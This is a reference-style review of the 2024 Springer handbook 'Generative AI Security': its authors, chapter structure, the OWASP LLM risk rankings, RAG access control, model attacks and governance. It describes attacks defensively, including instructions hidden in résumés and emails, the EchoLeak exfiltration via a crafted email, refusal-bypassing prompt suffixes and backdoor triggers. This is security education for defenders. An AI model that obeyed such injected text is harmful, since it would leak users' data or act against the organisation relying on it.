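# Generative AI Security: Theories and Practices (Springer, 2024), edited by Ken Huang and others

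## What the book is, who wrote it and whom it is for

*Generative AI Security: Theories and Practices* is a ten-chapter handbook that Springer published in April 2024. It is about generative AI (GenAI), which produces new text, code, images or sound. The book distinguishes GenAI from discriminative AI, which sorts or labels existing material, as a spam filter does (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Most organisations first meet GenAI as a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

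An organisation that uses an LLM enlarges its attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. In an ordinary web application these are mostly forms, logins and network connections. An LLM adds every piece of text it reads. OWASP (2023), a foundation whose volunteers publish guidance on software security, gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé, so that when someone at the company asks the model for a summary, it describes the candidate as excellent. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of an organisation's security, is usually responsible for problems like this, and CISOs are among the book's main intended readers.

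According to Springer's website, *Generative AI Security* came out as an e-book on 5 April 2024 and in hardcover the next day, and has 338 pages plus 35 of front matter. Springer put it in a business series, Future of Business and Finance, and sells the e-book in its business and management package. The first of the book's three parts (chapters 1 and 2) explains how GenAI works and what new risks it brings. The second (chapters 3 to 7) covers regulation, security programs, data, models and applications. The third (chapters 8 to 10) covers daily operations and using GenAI for defence.

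Most of the text is behind a paywall. The public material consists of an abstract and a reference list for each chapter, and the detailed contents list in Huang's *Book Introduction* (2024). Readers can tell from these which topics the book covers and roughly how much space each gets, but seldom how good the advice is.

### How the book came about

Ken Huang, the lead editor, began the project in January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The authors kept revising chapters to cover new products and attacks. Huang saw that this could continue indefinitely and set a cutoff of 28 November 2023 for new material, so the book doesn't cover later attacks, products or laws.

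In the same introduction, Huang granted that a follow-up volume might be necessary, but was confident that the book's principles would stay relevant for "at least the next decade". Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as a principle. Giving a system no more access than it needs and keeping a record of where data came from were good practice long before LLMs, and both will probably outlast the current models. Chapter 10, by contrast, surveys 23 tools and platforms available in 2023, and such a list is unlikely to stay current for ten years. Agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools, are a harder case. The 2024 book has one section on securing them, in chapter 7, and a short introduction in chapter 1. The University of San Francisco's *Ken Huang* profile lists a whole book on the subject, *Agentic AI: Theories and Practices*, which Springer published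 in July 2025, fifteen months after the earlier book.

Huang counts 39 people in the project: himself, five co-editors, 19 other co-authors, and 14 people who reviewed the book and wrote forewords or short recommendations. He is the first-named author of all ten chapters. Each co-editor co-wrote exactly one chapter, and of the other 19 authors only Daniel Wu and Grace Huang worked on two. Although it has six editors and 25 authors, the book is closer to a handbook that one person wrote with changing partners than to a collection of independent papers. Readers can expect more consistency and less disagreement between chapters than in most edited volumes.

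### The editors and their frameworks

According to the biographies on the publisher's page, Huang has more than 20 years' experience in application security, identity management and cloud security, has written several books on blockchain, and runs DistributedApps.ai, which sells GenAI training and consulting. Yang Wang is a mathematician and a vice-president of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, founded SingularityNET and was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, maker of the Sophia robot. Yale Li had been chief cybersecurity expert at Huawei since 2014. Sean Wright runs security at Universal Music Group, and Jyoti Ponnapalli heads innovation strategy and research at Truist, an American bank. The group has a lot of experience in running security, but none of the six biographies mentions research on attacking machine-learning models, the academic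 field behind much of chapter 6.

Two outside organisations matter more to the book's contents than any of these employers. One is the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes guidance on securing cloud services. When the book came out, Huang co-chaired two of its AI safety working groups and was vice-president of research for its Greater China Region, which Li chaired. Two more authors were on the CSA's staff. John Yeoh, its vice-president of research, co-wrote chapter 4, and Daniele Catteddu, its chief technology officer, co-wrote chapter 5. The page for the CSA's AI Controls Framework, a working group that defines security controls for AI, lists both Huang and Catteddu.

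The other is OWASP. Huang was a core member of the team behind the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a community-written list of the main security risks in software built on language models. In the October 2023 version, OWASP also credits Sandy Dunn, Vishwas Manral and Ads Dawson, who led that release. All three wrote for the book.

The book's choice of frameworks reflects these ties. Chapter 7, which Dawson co-wrote, opens with the OWASP list and later applies the Cloud Controls Matrix, the CSA's catalogue of security controls for cloud services. Chapter 4's recommended resources include the CSA, OWASP and the US standards agency NIST. Huang also took part in NIST's public working group on generative AI. Readers whose auditors or customers already use these frameworks benefit from having them explained by people who helped to write them. But the same people had little reason to ask whether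 another framework would work better, and their choice should not be mistaken for the result of a comparison.

### Where the pages go

The catalogue entry for the eighth chapter, *From LLMOps to DevSecOps for GenAI* (2024), gives page ranges for every chapter except the third, whose pages must fall between those of the second and fourth.

| Chapter | Pages | Length | Authors besides Ken Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
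| 1. Foundations of Generative AI | 3–30 | 28 | Yang Wang, Xiaochen Zhang |
| 2. Navigating the GenAI Security Landscape | 31–58 | 28 | Jyoti Ponnapalli, Jeff Tantsura, Kevin T. Shin |
| 3. AI Regulations | within 59–98 | 40 at most | Aditi Joshi, Sandy Dunn, Nick Hamilton |
| 4. Build Your Security Program for GenAI | 99–132 | 34 | John Yeoh, Sean Wright, Henry Wang |
| 5. GenAI Data Security | 133–162 | 30 | Jerry Huang, Daniele Catteddu |
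| 6. GenAI Model Security | 163–198 | 36 | Ben Goertzel, Daniel Wu, Anita Xie |
| 7. GenAI Application Level Security | 199–237 | 39 | Grace Huang, Ads Dawson, Daniel Wu |
| 8. From LLMOps to DevSecOps for GenAI | 241–269 | 29 | Vishwas Manral, Wickey Wang |
| 9. Utilizing Prompt Engineering to Operationalize Cybersecurity | 271–303 | 33 | Grace Huang, Yuyan Duan, Ju Hyun |
| 10. Use GenAI Tools to Boost Your Security Posture | 305–338 | 34 | Yale Li, Patricia Thaine |

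Chapters 5 to 7, on data, models and applications, cover what most people would expect from the title. They take up 105 pages, or 31% of the book. Chapters 9 and 10 take up another 67 pages (20%) and are mainly about using GenAI to defend other systems. They cover how a security analyst can write better prompts and which products to look at. Someone who buys the book only to secure a chatbot will have limited use for these two chapters, although chapter 9 has a section on the risks and misuse of prompts and some of the tools in chapter 10 protect LLMs themselves.

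Huang writes that the book is "not a speculative foray into future dystopias or humanity's existential risks" and sticks to problems that organisations have today. The contents list mostly fits this description. Chapter 6 strays furthest from it, with a section on the threat from quantum computers and another on alignment, the problem of getting a model to act as its developers intend. Chapter 3 starts from the idea of a world body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The book is not for readers who want arguments about whether AI could escape human control.

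### Chapters 1 and 2: the groundwork

Chapter 1 introduces how GenAI works for readers who know security but not machine learning. Huang, Wang and Zhang start with neural networks, which pass numbers from an input layer through hidden layers to an output layer. They then explain backpropagation, a central part of training. After the network makes a prediction, the training program measures the error and uses backpropagation to calculate, from the output backward, how much each connection contributed to it. The program then adjusts each connection slightly and repeats the process many times.

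The book then covers older designs before turning to the two that made GenAI possible. Transformers, the design behind LLMs, use a mechanism called attention to calculate how strongly each word in a text bears on the others. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step, so they can start with pure noise and end with a new picture. The design of transformers matters for security because they process the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one stretch of text. According to OWASP, the résumé trick works because LLMs do not separate instructions from outside data, so no defence inside the model is foolproof.

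The chapter ends with four research topics that looked promising in 2023. Federated learning, which trains a model across many devices or organisations without gathering their raw data in one place, is clearly relevant to privacy, and agents have since become a large subject in security. The other two are Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, a proposed replacement for backpropagation, and Meta's I-JEPA, an image model that learns by predicting missing parts of a picture in abstract form. Reading about these two probably wouldn't change what a security team does. Anyone who has taken a machine-learning course can skip the chapter.

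Huang and colleagues describe Chapter 2, on business, as a high-level exploration, and its contents list fits that description. The chapter covers why companies adopt GenAI, which threats follow and why executives should care. It then gives a roadmap for CISOs and business leaders, and ends with the effect on security workers' jobs.

The roadmap has three headings: "Security Leadership in the Age of GenAI", building a resilient security program, and "Collaboration, Communication, and Culture of Security". Judging by these, it is mostly about who takes charge and how security staff work with the rest of the company; chapter 4 covers policies and procedures in detail. The roadmap probably runs to six pages or fewer, since the chapter's 28 pages cover 14 topics and also include a summary, questions and references. A CISO can use it to open a discussion with the board, but a plan with owners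 and deadlines would need much more detail.

*Top 5 Cybersecurity Trends in the Era of Generative AI* (Huang, 2023), a blog post from the same months, gives some of the reasoning behind the chapter's last part, on security jobs. It summarises discussions at a CSA event in Seattle. Huang argued that companies used to write their business processes into fixed code, which was slow and error-prone to change, whereas with GenAI they can change a process by rewording or reordering prompts. Existing security controls suit software that does the same thing every time, which GenAI doesn't, and an attacker who gains control of the prompts could redirect the process. Few security professionals understood both security and GenAI well enough to deal with this. Chapter 2 has matching sections on rebuilding applications with GenAI and on learning GenAI as a skill.

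Huang also expected the attack surface to spread to small devices. Compression techniques let models run on industrial sensors or health monitors, which often lack the computing power for serious security software, and one compromised device might endanger a whole network. The post gives no figures or incidents to show how common this was, and no numbers to support its main prediction that companies would rebuild all business applications with GenAI. The argument about prompts is still sound without this evidence, because it follows from how the software works.

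### Who should read which chapters

The publisher lists cybersecurity professionals, CISOs, AI researchers, developers, architects and college students as the intended readers, and Huang adds educators and policymakers. Every chapter ends with a summary and review questions, so the book can be used as a course text. Huang teaches a graduate course on generative AI for data security at the University of San Francisco.

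Of these readers, perhaps only the students need all ten chapters. They can start at the beginning and use the questions to check themselves. A CISO should read chapters 2 and 4, then chapter 3 for an overview of the law as it stood in late 2023. Developers and architects will find most of what concerns them in chapter 7, on applications, and chapter 8, on running LLMs day to day and building security checks into every stage of development. They also need chapter 5 if their system stores company documents for a model to search. Security engineers should begin with chapters 5 to 7, then read chapter 9 if they want to use an LLM in their own work.

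AI researchers will get the least from the book. Chapter 6, the closest to their field, covers 18 topics in 36 pages, including nine kinds of threat to models, from backdoors to tampering with training settings. With an average of two pages on each topic, a researcher will learn little more than what the threats are called and where to read more. That may be enough of a start for a security engineer who is new to these threats.

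## Securing data, models and applications

### Data: from collection to disposal

Chapter 5 follows an organisation's data through collection, cleaning, storage, transmission, provenance (the record of where data came from) and disposal. The order is useful because a mistake at one step usually carries through all the later ones. Data is probably also the right place to start. In ISC2's *Securing Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems in the Cloud* (2026), practitioners who built document-search assistants report that their first security problem was in the source documents, not the language model.

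Collecting less data is the easiest protection, since a leak can't expose data that the organisation never gathered. This is a large part of privacy by design, which the chapter covers under data collection. Cleaning then removes personal details that the system doesn't need. Huang (2023), in *Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications*, puts anonymisation before every other processing step. Cleaning can also catch material that an attacker has planted. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends countering hidden instructions in résumés with extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden text, and checking every document before it enters the system.

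Storage has changed the most. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model with the question. To search by meaning, the application turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores the embeddings and finds those nearest to the question's embedding. OWASP warns that attackers can invert embeddings and recover a significant amount of the source text, even though the numbers mean nothing to a human reader. A copy of the vector database therefore needs the same protection as a copy of the documents.

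Chapter 5 has a section on encrypting vector databases. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk or a backup, but ordinary encryption doesn't preserve the distances between embeddings, so the system has to decrypt them to search. In a November 2023 post, Huang noted that many vendors didn't support encryption natively and that engineers might have to add their own layer. He also listed research alternatives, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but acknowledged that fully homomorphic encryption may be too slow for real-time use. For most organisations the realistic choice is ordinary encryption plus access control. Security then depends mostly on access control, because anyone with a valid login gets decrypted results.

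Secure transmission, which is mostly ordinary IT security, stops outsiders from reading or altering data as it moves between the database, the application and the model provider. Provenance records prevent little by themselves, but they help after something has gone wrong. If a supplier's dataset turns out to contain planted text, a team with good records can find every model and index that used it. Disposal takes more than deleting a document, because that leaves behind its embeddings, its backups and whatever a model learned from it. A team can track down the embeddings and backups, but removing what a model has learned is still a research problem, which chapter 6 discusses in a section on machine unlearning.

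Chapter 5 has no heading about users' prompts or the model's answers, although staff can easily paste confidential material into a chatbot. OWASP's 2026 data security guide covers prompts, answers and training data, and is a good supplement.

### How the attacks on models work

Chapter 6 lists nine threats to models. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) instead sort attacks by direction: an attacker can use a model to get at data, use data to corrupt a model, or use one model to copy another.

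Model inversion and membership inference are attacks that reveal information about a model's training data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs training material from the model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data. This can work because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

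Adversarial inputs contain small changes that cause a large error in a model's output. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, give the example of a car's vision system that mistakes a stop sign with a few stickers on it for a yield sign. For language models, the chapter has a section on prompt suffixes, which are strings of text that attackers add to a request to get past a model's refusals. To insert a backdoor, an attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

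Distillation normally means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and developers do it all the time. It becomes an attack when someone does it to a competitor's model without permission. Resource exhaustion is simpler: the attacker sends requests that are cheap to write and expensive to answer. A limit of 100 requests a minute gives weak protection, because it treats a 200-token question and a 100,000-token document alike, though the document contains 500 times as much text to process. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read.)

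These attacks also affect one another, which is easy to miss when they are listed as nine separate threats. Wang and Luan cite research in which poisoned training data made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and other work in which a stolen copy helped attackers recover training data. In another case the effect was the opposite, and a backdoor made a model harder to copy. Because the attacks are connected, a security team can use one control against several of them. Limits on bulk querying, for instance, slow down both copying and attempts to extract training data.

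An organisation that rents a model through a cloud service can't inspect the training data for backdoors or change how the provider trained the model. It can ask the provider about both, limit usage and control what it adds. If it fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own examples), it becomes responsible for most of the issues covered in chapter 6.

### Which defences hold up

The abstract of chapter 6 describes its remedies as "potential techniques", and the support for them varies a lot. Differential privacy has the firmest theory behind it. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

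P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one person's data barely changes what training is likely to produce. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training. The number ε (epsilon) limits how large the change may be, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which is zero in the examples here.

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11. If some result has a 10% probability without Ana's record, it has at most an 11% probability with it. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, and the 10% can rise to 27%. The factor also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that Ana's record was in the data can become at most 52.5% sure when ε = 0.1, and 73% sure when ε = 1. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000 and the formal guarantee is close to worthless. A vendor's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little without the values of ε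 and δ.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same fact about Ana appears in 50 records, ε = 0.1 for each record becomes ε = 5 for the fact, which means the fact could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to 148. The added noise usually reduces accuracy. Differential privacy in training also doesn't protect documents that a RAG system retrieves later, and many companies keep their confidential material in those documents. It makes most sense for fine-tuning on sensitive records.

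Quantum-resistant encryption had no final standards when the book came out. NIST published the first ones in August 2024, so organisations can now use it to protect stored models and data, but it doesn't affect how a model responds to a malicious prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and developers train the model towards the better-rated ones, is standard practice. It makes models refuse many harmful requests, but it isn't a security boundary, because the prompt-suffix attacks can bypass it.

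Blockchain provenance remains speculative. It would record models and datasets in a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change, so that anyone can check for later tampering. Digital signatures and an ordinary log serve the same purpose when the parties trust someone to keep the log, as they normally do within one company. A ledger also cannot show that a dataset was clean when someone registered it. Goertzel's SingularityNET, a blockchain-based AI marketplace, and Huang's books on blockchain may explain why the subject gets its own section.

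The chapter also covers alignment, bias and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). It discusses the security of frontier models (the most capable ones) through an approach that Anthropic proposed. These topics matter mainly to companies that build models.

### Applications and the changing OWASP list

Most organisations build on someone else's model, so they will find the most to do in chapter 7. The chapter is based on the October 2023 version of the OWASP list, which has had two new editions since. The table lists the risks under their latest names, with the rank of each.

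| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
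| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Prompt injection, in which a model follows text it received as data as if it were an instruction, has stayed at the top of OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, has risen the most since 2023. Hidden context exposure means revealing the instructions and tool descriptions that developers give a model out of the user's sight. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* relays advice to assume that users can discover this material and to keep passwords out of it.

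The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August, is the first to use incident data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis that quotes the document, the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639. The incidents determined one-quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners still determined the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because defenders work so hard on prompt injection that few clean cases reach the databases.

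That may be right, but the count isn't enough to tell, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, and a company whose chatbot followed a hidden instruction may never report it. Conversely, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it ranked near the top in the incident record. A team that uses the list to set priorities should treat the ranks as rough and consider what its own system can read and do.

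### A bank assistant with 10,000 documents

Chapter 7 next covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In his separate post on RAG, Huang recommends controls at every stage, including permission checks at retrieval and a check on the finished answer, but he doesn't say which matters more. The following example was written for this reference and uses invented figures.

A bank's assistant might search 10,000 internal documents, including 500 restricted files on fraud investigations. When a branch employee without clearance asks a question, the assistant retrieves the ten best matches. If the system first filters the documents by the employee's permissions, it searches only the other 9,500, and correctly marked restricted text never reaches the model.

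Suppose the bank filters only the answer, so the search covers all 10,000 documents. If restricted files match as often as any others, the chance that at least one is among the ten retrieved is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The model would then receive restricted text for roughly 400 of every 1,000 questions. If all 400 answers would reveal some of that text and the filter catches 95% of them, 20 still get through. Questions about fraud would retrieve restricted files much more often, since those files cover the same subject. A filter can catch an account number, but it will probably miss "I'd hold off on approving that loan", which reveals an investigation without mentioning it.

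Filtering before retrieval depends on correct labels. If staff forgot to mark ten of the 500 files, every employee can reach those ten, though an answer filter might catch the account numbers in them. Filtering before retrieval also doesn't stop someone from piecing together a secret from several documents they are allowed to read. If separate customers share the vector database, attackers may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even with login controls in place, as SC Media notes. So the bank needs both filters, but it should rely mainly on filtering before retrieval. That filter must also use the employee's permissions, because an assistant that searches with its own account, which can open everything, will fetch restricted files for anyone who asks.

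Neither filter is designed to stop an attack that uses the user's own access against them. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft patched in May 2025, allowed such an attack. According to Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, one crafted email could make Copilot send secrets to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. In the bank, a permission filter would let through every document involved, because the employee is allowed to read them all. Preventing the assistant from loading outside images or links in its answers helps, as does treating incoming email as untrusted.

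Huang is also too optimistic about query validation. The post says that validating each query ensures that only legitimate requests reach the vector database, but it later calls input validation for natural language "an ongoing research effort", which is the better basis for planning.

### ReAct, agents and gateways

In the ReAct pattern, a model reasons about what it needs, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and repeats until it can answer. This loop creates a security problem because every tool result might contain instructions, and the model's next action depends on that result. An injected instruction usually causes a chatbot to give a bad answer, but it might cause an agent that can make payments to move money.

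Chapter 7 has aged most in its section on agents, which consists of two short parts about "LAMs" (large action models), a term that never became standard. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. In September 2026, it added the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing limits on agents while they run (OWASP, 2026).

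Research has moved in the same direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue that defences designed for systems that take in and return text don't fully carry over to systems that act. Radanliev and colleagues conclude that no single defence protects every layer of an agent. Their own experiments attacked only image classifiers, so their conclusion about agents rests on earlier studies and argument, though it is rarely disputed.

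In *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments*, Mok, Jo and Lee (2026) took 38 cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and compared the stages of each attack with a widely used US government model for access security. That model had no directly relevant control for 59.7% of the stages. The researchers had a reason to find gaps because they were proposing a replacement, but their explanation is convincing. Access rules determine whether an agent may open the payments system but do little to control what it does once inside. The paper recommends "least agency", which limits the data an agent can reach and the tools it may call, how often, and under what conditions.

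The 2023 OWASP list already contained much of this advice. It told developers to treat the model as an untrusted user, give it minimal permissions and require a person's approval before actions such as sending or deleting emails. Invicti quotes a blunter passage from the 2026 edition: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". Developers should assume that the model will sometimes fail and design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when it does.

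Chapter 7 also covers LLM gateways, which are checkpoints between an application and the model. A gateway can remove personal data from prompts, log requests and block known attacks. It gives a company one place to enforce its rules, but it examines text, so a well-disguised instruction can pass. The section introduces LLM Shield and Private AI. Private AI's chief executive, Patricia Thaine, co-wrote chapter 10 of the book. The next section describes Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's AI cloud services as of 2023, so the vendors' current documentation is a better guide to them.

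### From the Cloud Controls Matrix to the AI Controls Matrix

The last part of chapter 7 applies the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) to banking. *Applying the AIS Domain of the CCM to Generative AI* (Huang, 2023) follows nearly the same headings and probably gives a good idea of the argument. The CCM has 197 control objectives in 17 domains. Huang gives a banking example for each of the seven on application and interface security. For a chatbot named BankBot, the bank should write down who may train and change the model, test automatically that it doesn't reveal account details, and tell customers if it has leaked their transactions.

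These requirements are sensible, but only three of the seven examples involve BankBot. The others concern loan eligibility, loan defaults, market forecasts and fraud detection, which are mostly jobs for predictive models. Readers learn little from them about the problems that GenAI adds.

Huang then proposes seven new controls, as the book does under the heading "Potential New Controls Needed". The post's list includes filtering generated content, verifying data sources, validating inputs and limiting how many requests an AI system sends to other systems. It has no control over which actions an agent may take or when a person must approve them. That gap was understandable in late 2023, but it is serious now that excessive agency is third on the OWASP list.

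In its AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2025) has since built what Huang was sketching. The matrix launched in July 2025 with 243 controls in 18 domains, and assigns responsibilities to cloud providers, model providers and application developers. Catteddu (2025), who co-wrote Chapter 5, presented it in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026. Its Model Security domain has 13 controls covering model integrity, the protection of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and security while the model is running, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Version 1.1 also comes with 320 assessment questions and a mapping to the EU AI Act.

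A bank preparing for an audit today should start with the newer matrix and use chapter 7 for worked examples. Huang's position also seems to have shifted. The 2023 post called the CCM ideally suited to GenAI, but Huang (2025), in *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA*, warns that "the old security playbooks don't always apply".

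## Setting policy, running a security program and following the law

### From a rule to the steps that enforce it

The controls in chapters 5 to 7 work only if someone is responsible for them, and chapter 4 covers how to assign that responsibility. Huang, Yeoh, Wright and Wang divide a security program into policies, processes and procedures. A policy states what is required, a process sets out who does what and when, and a procedure gives the exact steps.

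Suppose a bank wants to keep customer data out of public chatbots. A one-sentence policy might allow staff to enter customer data only into GenAI tools that the security team has approved. In the approval process, a department requests a tool, an analyst and a lawyer review it within ten working days, the CISO settles disagreements, and approval lapses after a year. Following the procedure, the analyst first checks whether the contract lets the vendor keep prompts or train on them. The analyst then pastes a made-up account number into the tool to see whether the bank's data-loss software catches it, adds the tool to the web proxy's approved list, and confirms from an ordinary staff laptop that an unapproved tool still doesn't load.

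The policy can stay the same for years, while the procedure changes whenever the bank buys a new proxy. Keeping them in separate documents means the board doesn't have to approve firewall settings. The process is the easiest of the three to forget. If the bank only writes the rule and blocks the websites, staff who need a tool have no way to get it approved, and some will use it on their phones instead.

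The security vendor Palo Alto Networks' *How to Build a Generative AI Security Policy* has a figure adapted from the book with six priorities for a policy:

1. Model integrity and security
2. Data privacy and ethical use
3. Robustness and resilience to attacks
4. Transparency and explainability
5. Compliance with AI-specific regulations and standards
6. Shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval

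A "top 6" is listed under chapter 4 in the table of contents, and the chapter's abstract covers model integrity, data privacy, resilience and regulatory adherence. The abstract doesn't mention transparency or shadow AI, so the adapted figure is the only evidence that they belong to the six. Palo Alto Networks has a reason to stress shadow AI because it sells software for controlling employees' use of AI tools, but the problem is real. An organisation that only rents models should probably start with shadow AI and data privacy, because the provider controls most of what affects model integrity.

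### Who decides

Chapter 4 also compares centralised, semi-centralised and decentralised governance. In a centralised structure, one group approves every use of GenAI. RSAC, which runs a large security conference, describes a Fortune 1000 company that sends all its GenAI proposals through a single review board. One group reviews every proposal and applies the same standard, which suits a company with few projects or strict regulators. The structure fails when proposals arrive faster than the board can review them. If a board can review 10 proposals a month and 25 arrive, 90 are waiting after six months, and departments start to bypass the board.

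In a decentralised structure, each business unit makes its own decisions, so the people deciding know the work and can move quickly. But one unit may approve a vendor that another has rejected, and nobody can say how many systems hold customer data, which is the first thing the CISO needs to know after an incident.

In a semi-centralised structure, a central team writes the rules and reviews risky projects, while the units approve the rest. A unit in a hurry has an incentive to call its own project low-risk. The central team can reduce this problem by checking a sample of the units' decisions and by replacing a general risk score with specific tests, such as whether the system reads customer data or can take actions. This structure is probably the best of the three for most large companies. In a small company, one person may do all of this work.

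Whatever the structure, Palo Alto Networks says the CISO or another central security leader should usually own the policy, working with legal, compliance, engineering and product teams. Security staff are already involved in GenAI governance at 88% of the companies in RSAC's survey of Fortune 1000 CISOs.

### Three resources for three jobs

Chapter 4 ends with a list of helpful resources, and a team can waste a lot of time by using one of them for another's job. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is for threat modelling. A team building a résumé screener would look through it for techniques that fit, such as instructions hidden in a document, and write down which control is supposed to stop each one. (The contents list calls it "MITRE ATT&CK's Atlas Matrix", but ATT&CK is MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, on which ATLAS is modelled.)

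The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open index of known failures in AI systems. The same team could search it for problems with the model it plans to use. Finding nothing is weak reassurance, because the index contains only failures that people have reported.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a management guide that helps a company assign responsibilities and keep reviewing its risks. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. In July 2024, after the book came out, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which is now the better starting point for most readers.

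### Turning policy into routine work

Chapter 8 covers LLMOps, the routine work of choosing, adapting, deploying and monitoring language models. LLMOps grew out of MLOps, which is the same work for machine learning in general. MLOps teams usually train their own models, but LLM teams more often start with someone else's, so the chapter's steps are selecting a base model, writing prompts, fine-tuning, running the model and monitoring it with human feedback.

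DevSecOps, which builds security checks into every stage of software development and operation, adds a check to each of these steps. The bank's rule about approved tools can become a test in its build pipeline, the automated system that assembles and releases software. If a developer's code calls a model that isn't on the approved list, the pipeline blocks the release. The chapter's heading "Shift to Left" refers to this practice of finding problems early, when they are easier to fix.

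A team should run each automated test of an LLM many times, because an attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so one run is enough. If a hidden instruction works on an LLM 2% of the time, a single run will usually miss it, but 150 independent runs have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.98^150). The team should also repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model, even if the team's own code hasn't changed.

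The chapter's references on measuring quality are a poor guide to security. They include introductions to BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written version. A summary that leaks a single account number can score almost as well as one that doesn't, so teams need separate tests for leaks and forbidden actions.

### Prompts for defenders

Chapter 9 teaches security staff to use LLMs in their work and covers nine prompting techniques. An analyst who sorts suspicious emails could use several of them. In zero-shot prompting, the analyst just asks the model whether an email is phishing. In few-shot prompting, the analyst also includes example emails with the correct verdicts. In chain-of-thought prompting, the analyst asks the model to reason in steps, for example by checking the sender, then the links, then the request.

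Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If each answer were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that gets an email wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

Few-shot examples are still useful because they show the model what this company counts as suspicious. Chain-of-thought prompting matters less than it did in 2023 because many current models reason in steps without being prompted to.

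Much of the text that analysts give an LLM comes from attackers, a risk that most office users face less often. A phishing email can contain a hidden line saying that the security team has already checked it. The chapter has a section on adversarial prompting, and Huang and colleagues call for "prudent practices" against such attacks. An LLM can safely move an email up the queue for human review, but its verdict alone shouldn't close a case.

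### How fast a product list ages

The 23 products in chapter 10 cover application security (three), data privacy and LLM security (six), threat detection (five), governance (two), monitoring and operations (three) and bias detection (four). At least five changed name, owner or form within about two years of the book's November 2023 cut-off.

| Product in chapter 10 | What happened | Year |
|---|---|---|
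| Duet AI | Google renamed it Gemini | 2024 |
| ThreatGPT | Zscaler bought its maker, Airgap Networks | 2024 |
| GitHub Advanced Security | GitHub split it into two products | 2025 |
| WhyLabs | The company closed its commercial service | 2025 |
| Lakera Guard | Check Point agreed to buy its maker, Lakera | 2025 |

Five of the 23 entries on the list (22%) have changed. If changes continued at that rate, half the list would be out of date in less than six years. One entry was already out of date in 2023, because Harver had bought Pymetrics, the maker of Audit AI, in 2022. Other entries, such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, have lasted better. Microsoft renamed Security Copilot and later changed the name back.

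A buyer can use the six categories to look for gaps, and the categories will stay useful longer than the named tools. The bias tools are an exception, because the chapter's references for all four date from 2018, when such tools mainly checked models that score people, such as job applicants. They are of limited use for judging a chatbot's answers.

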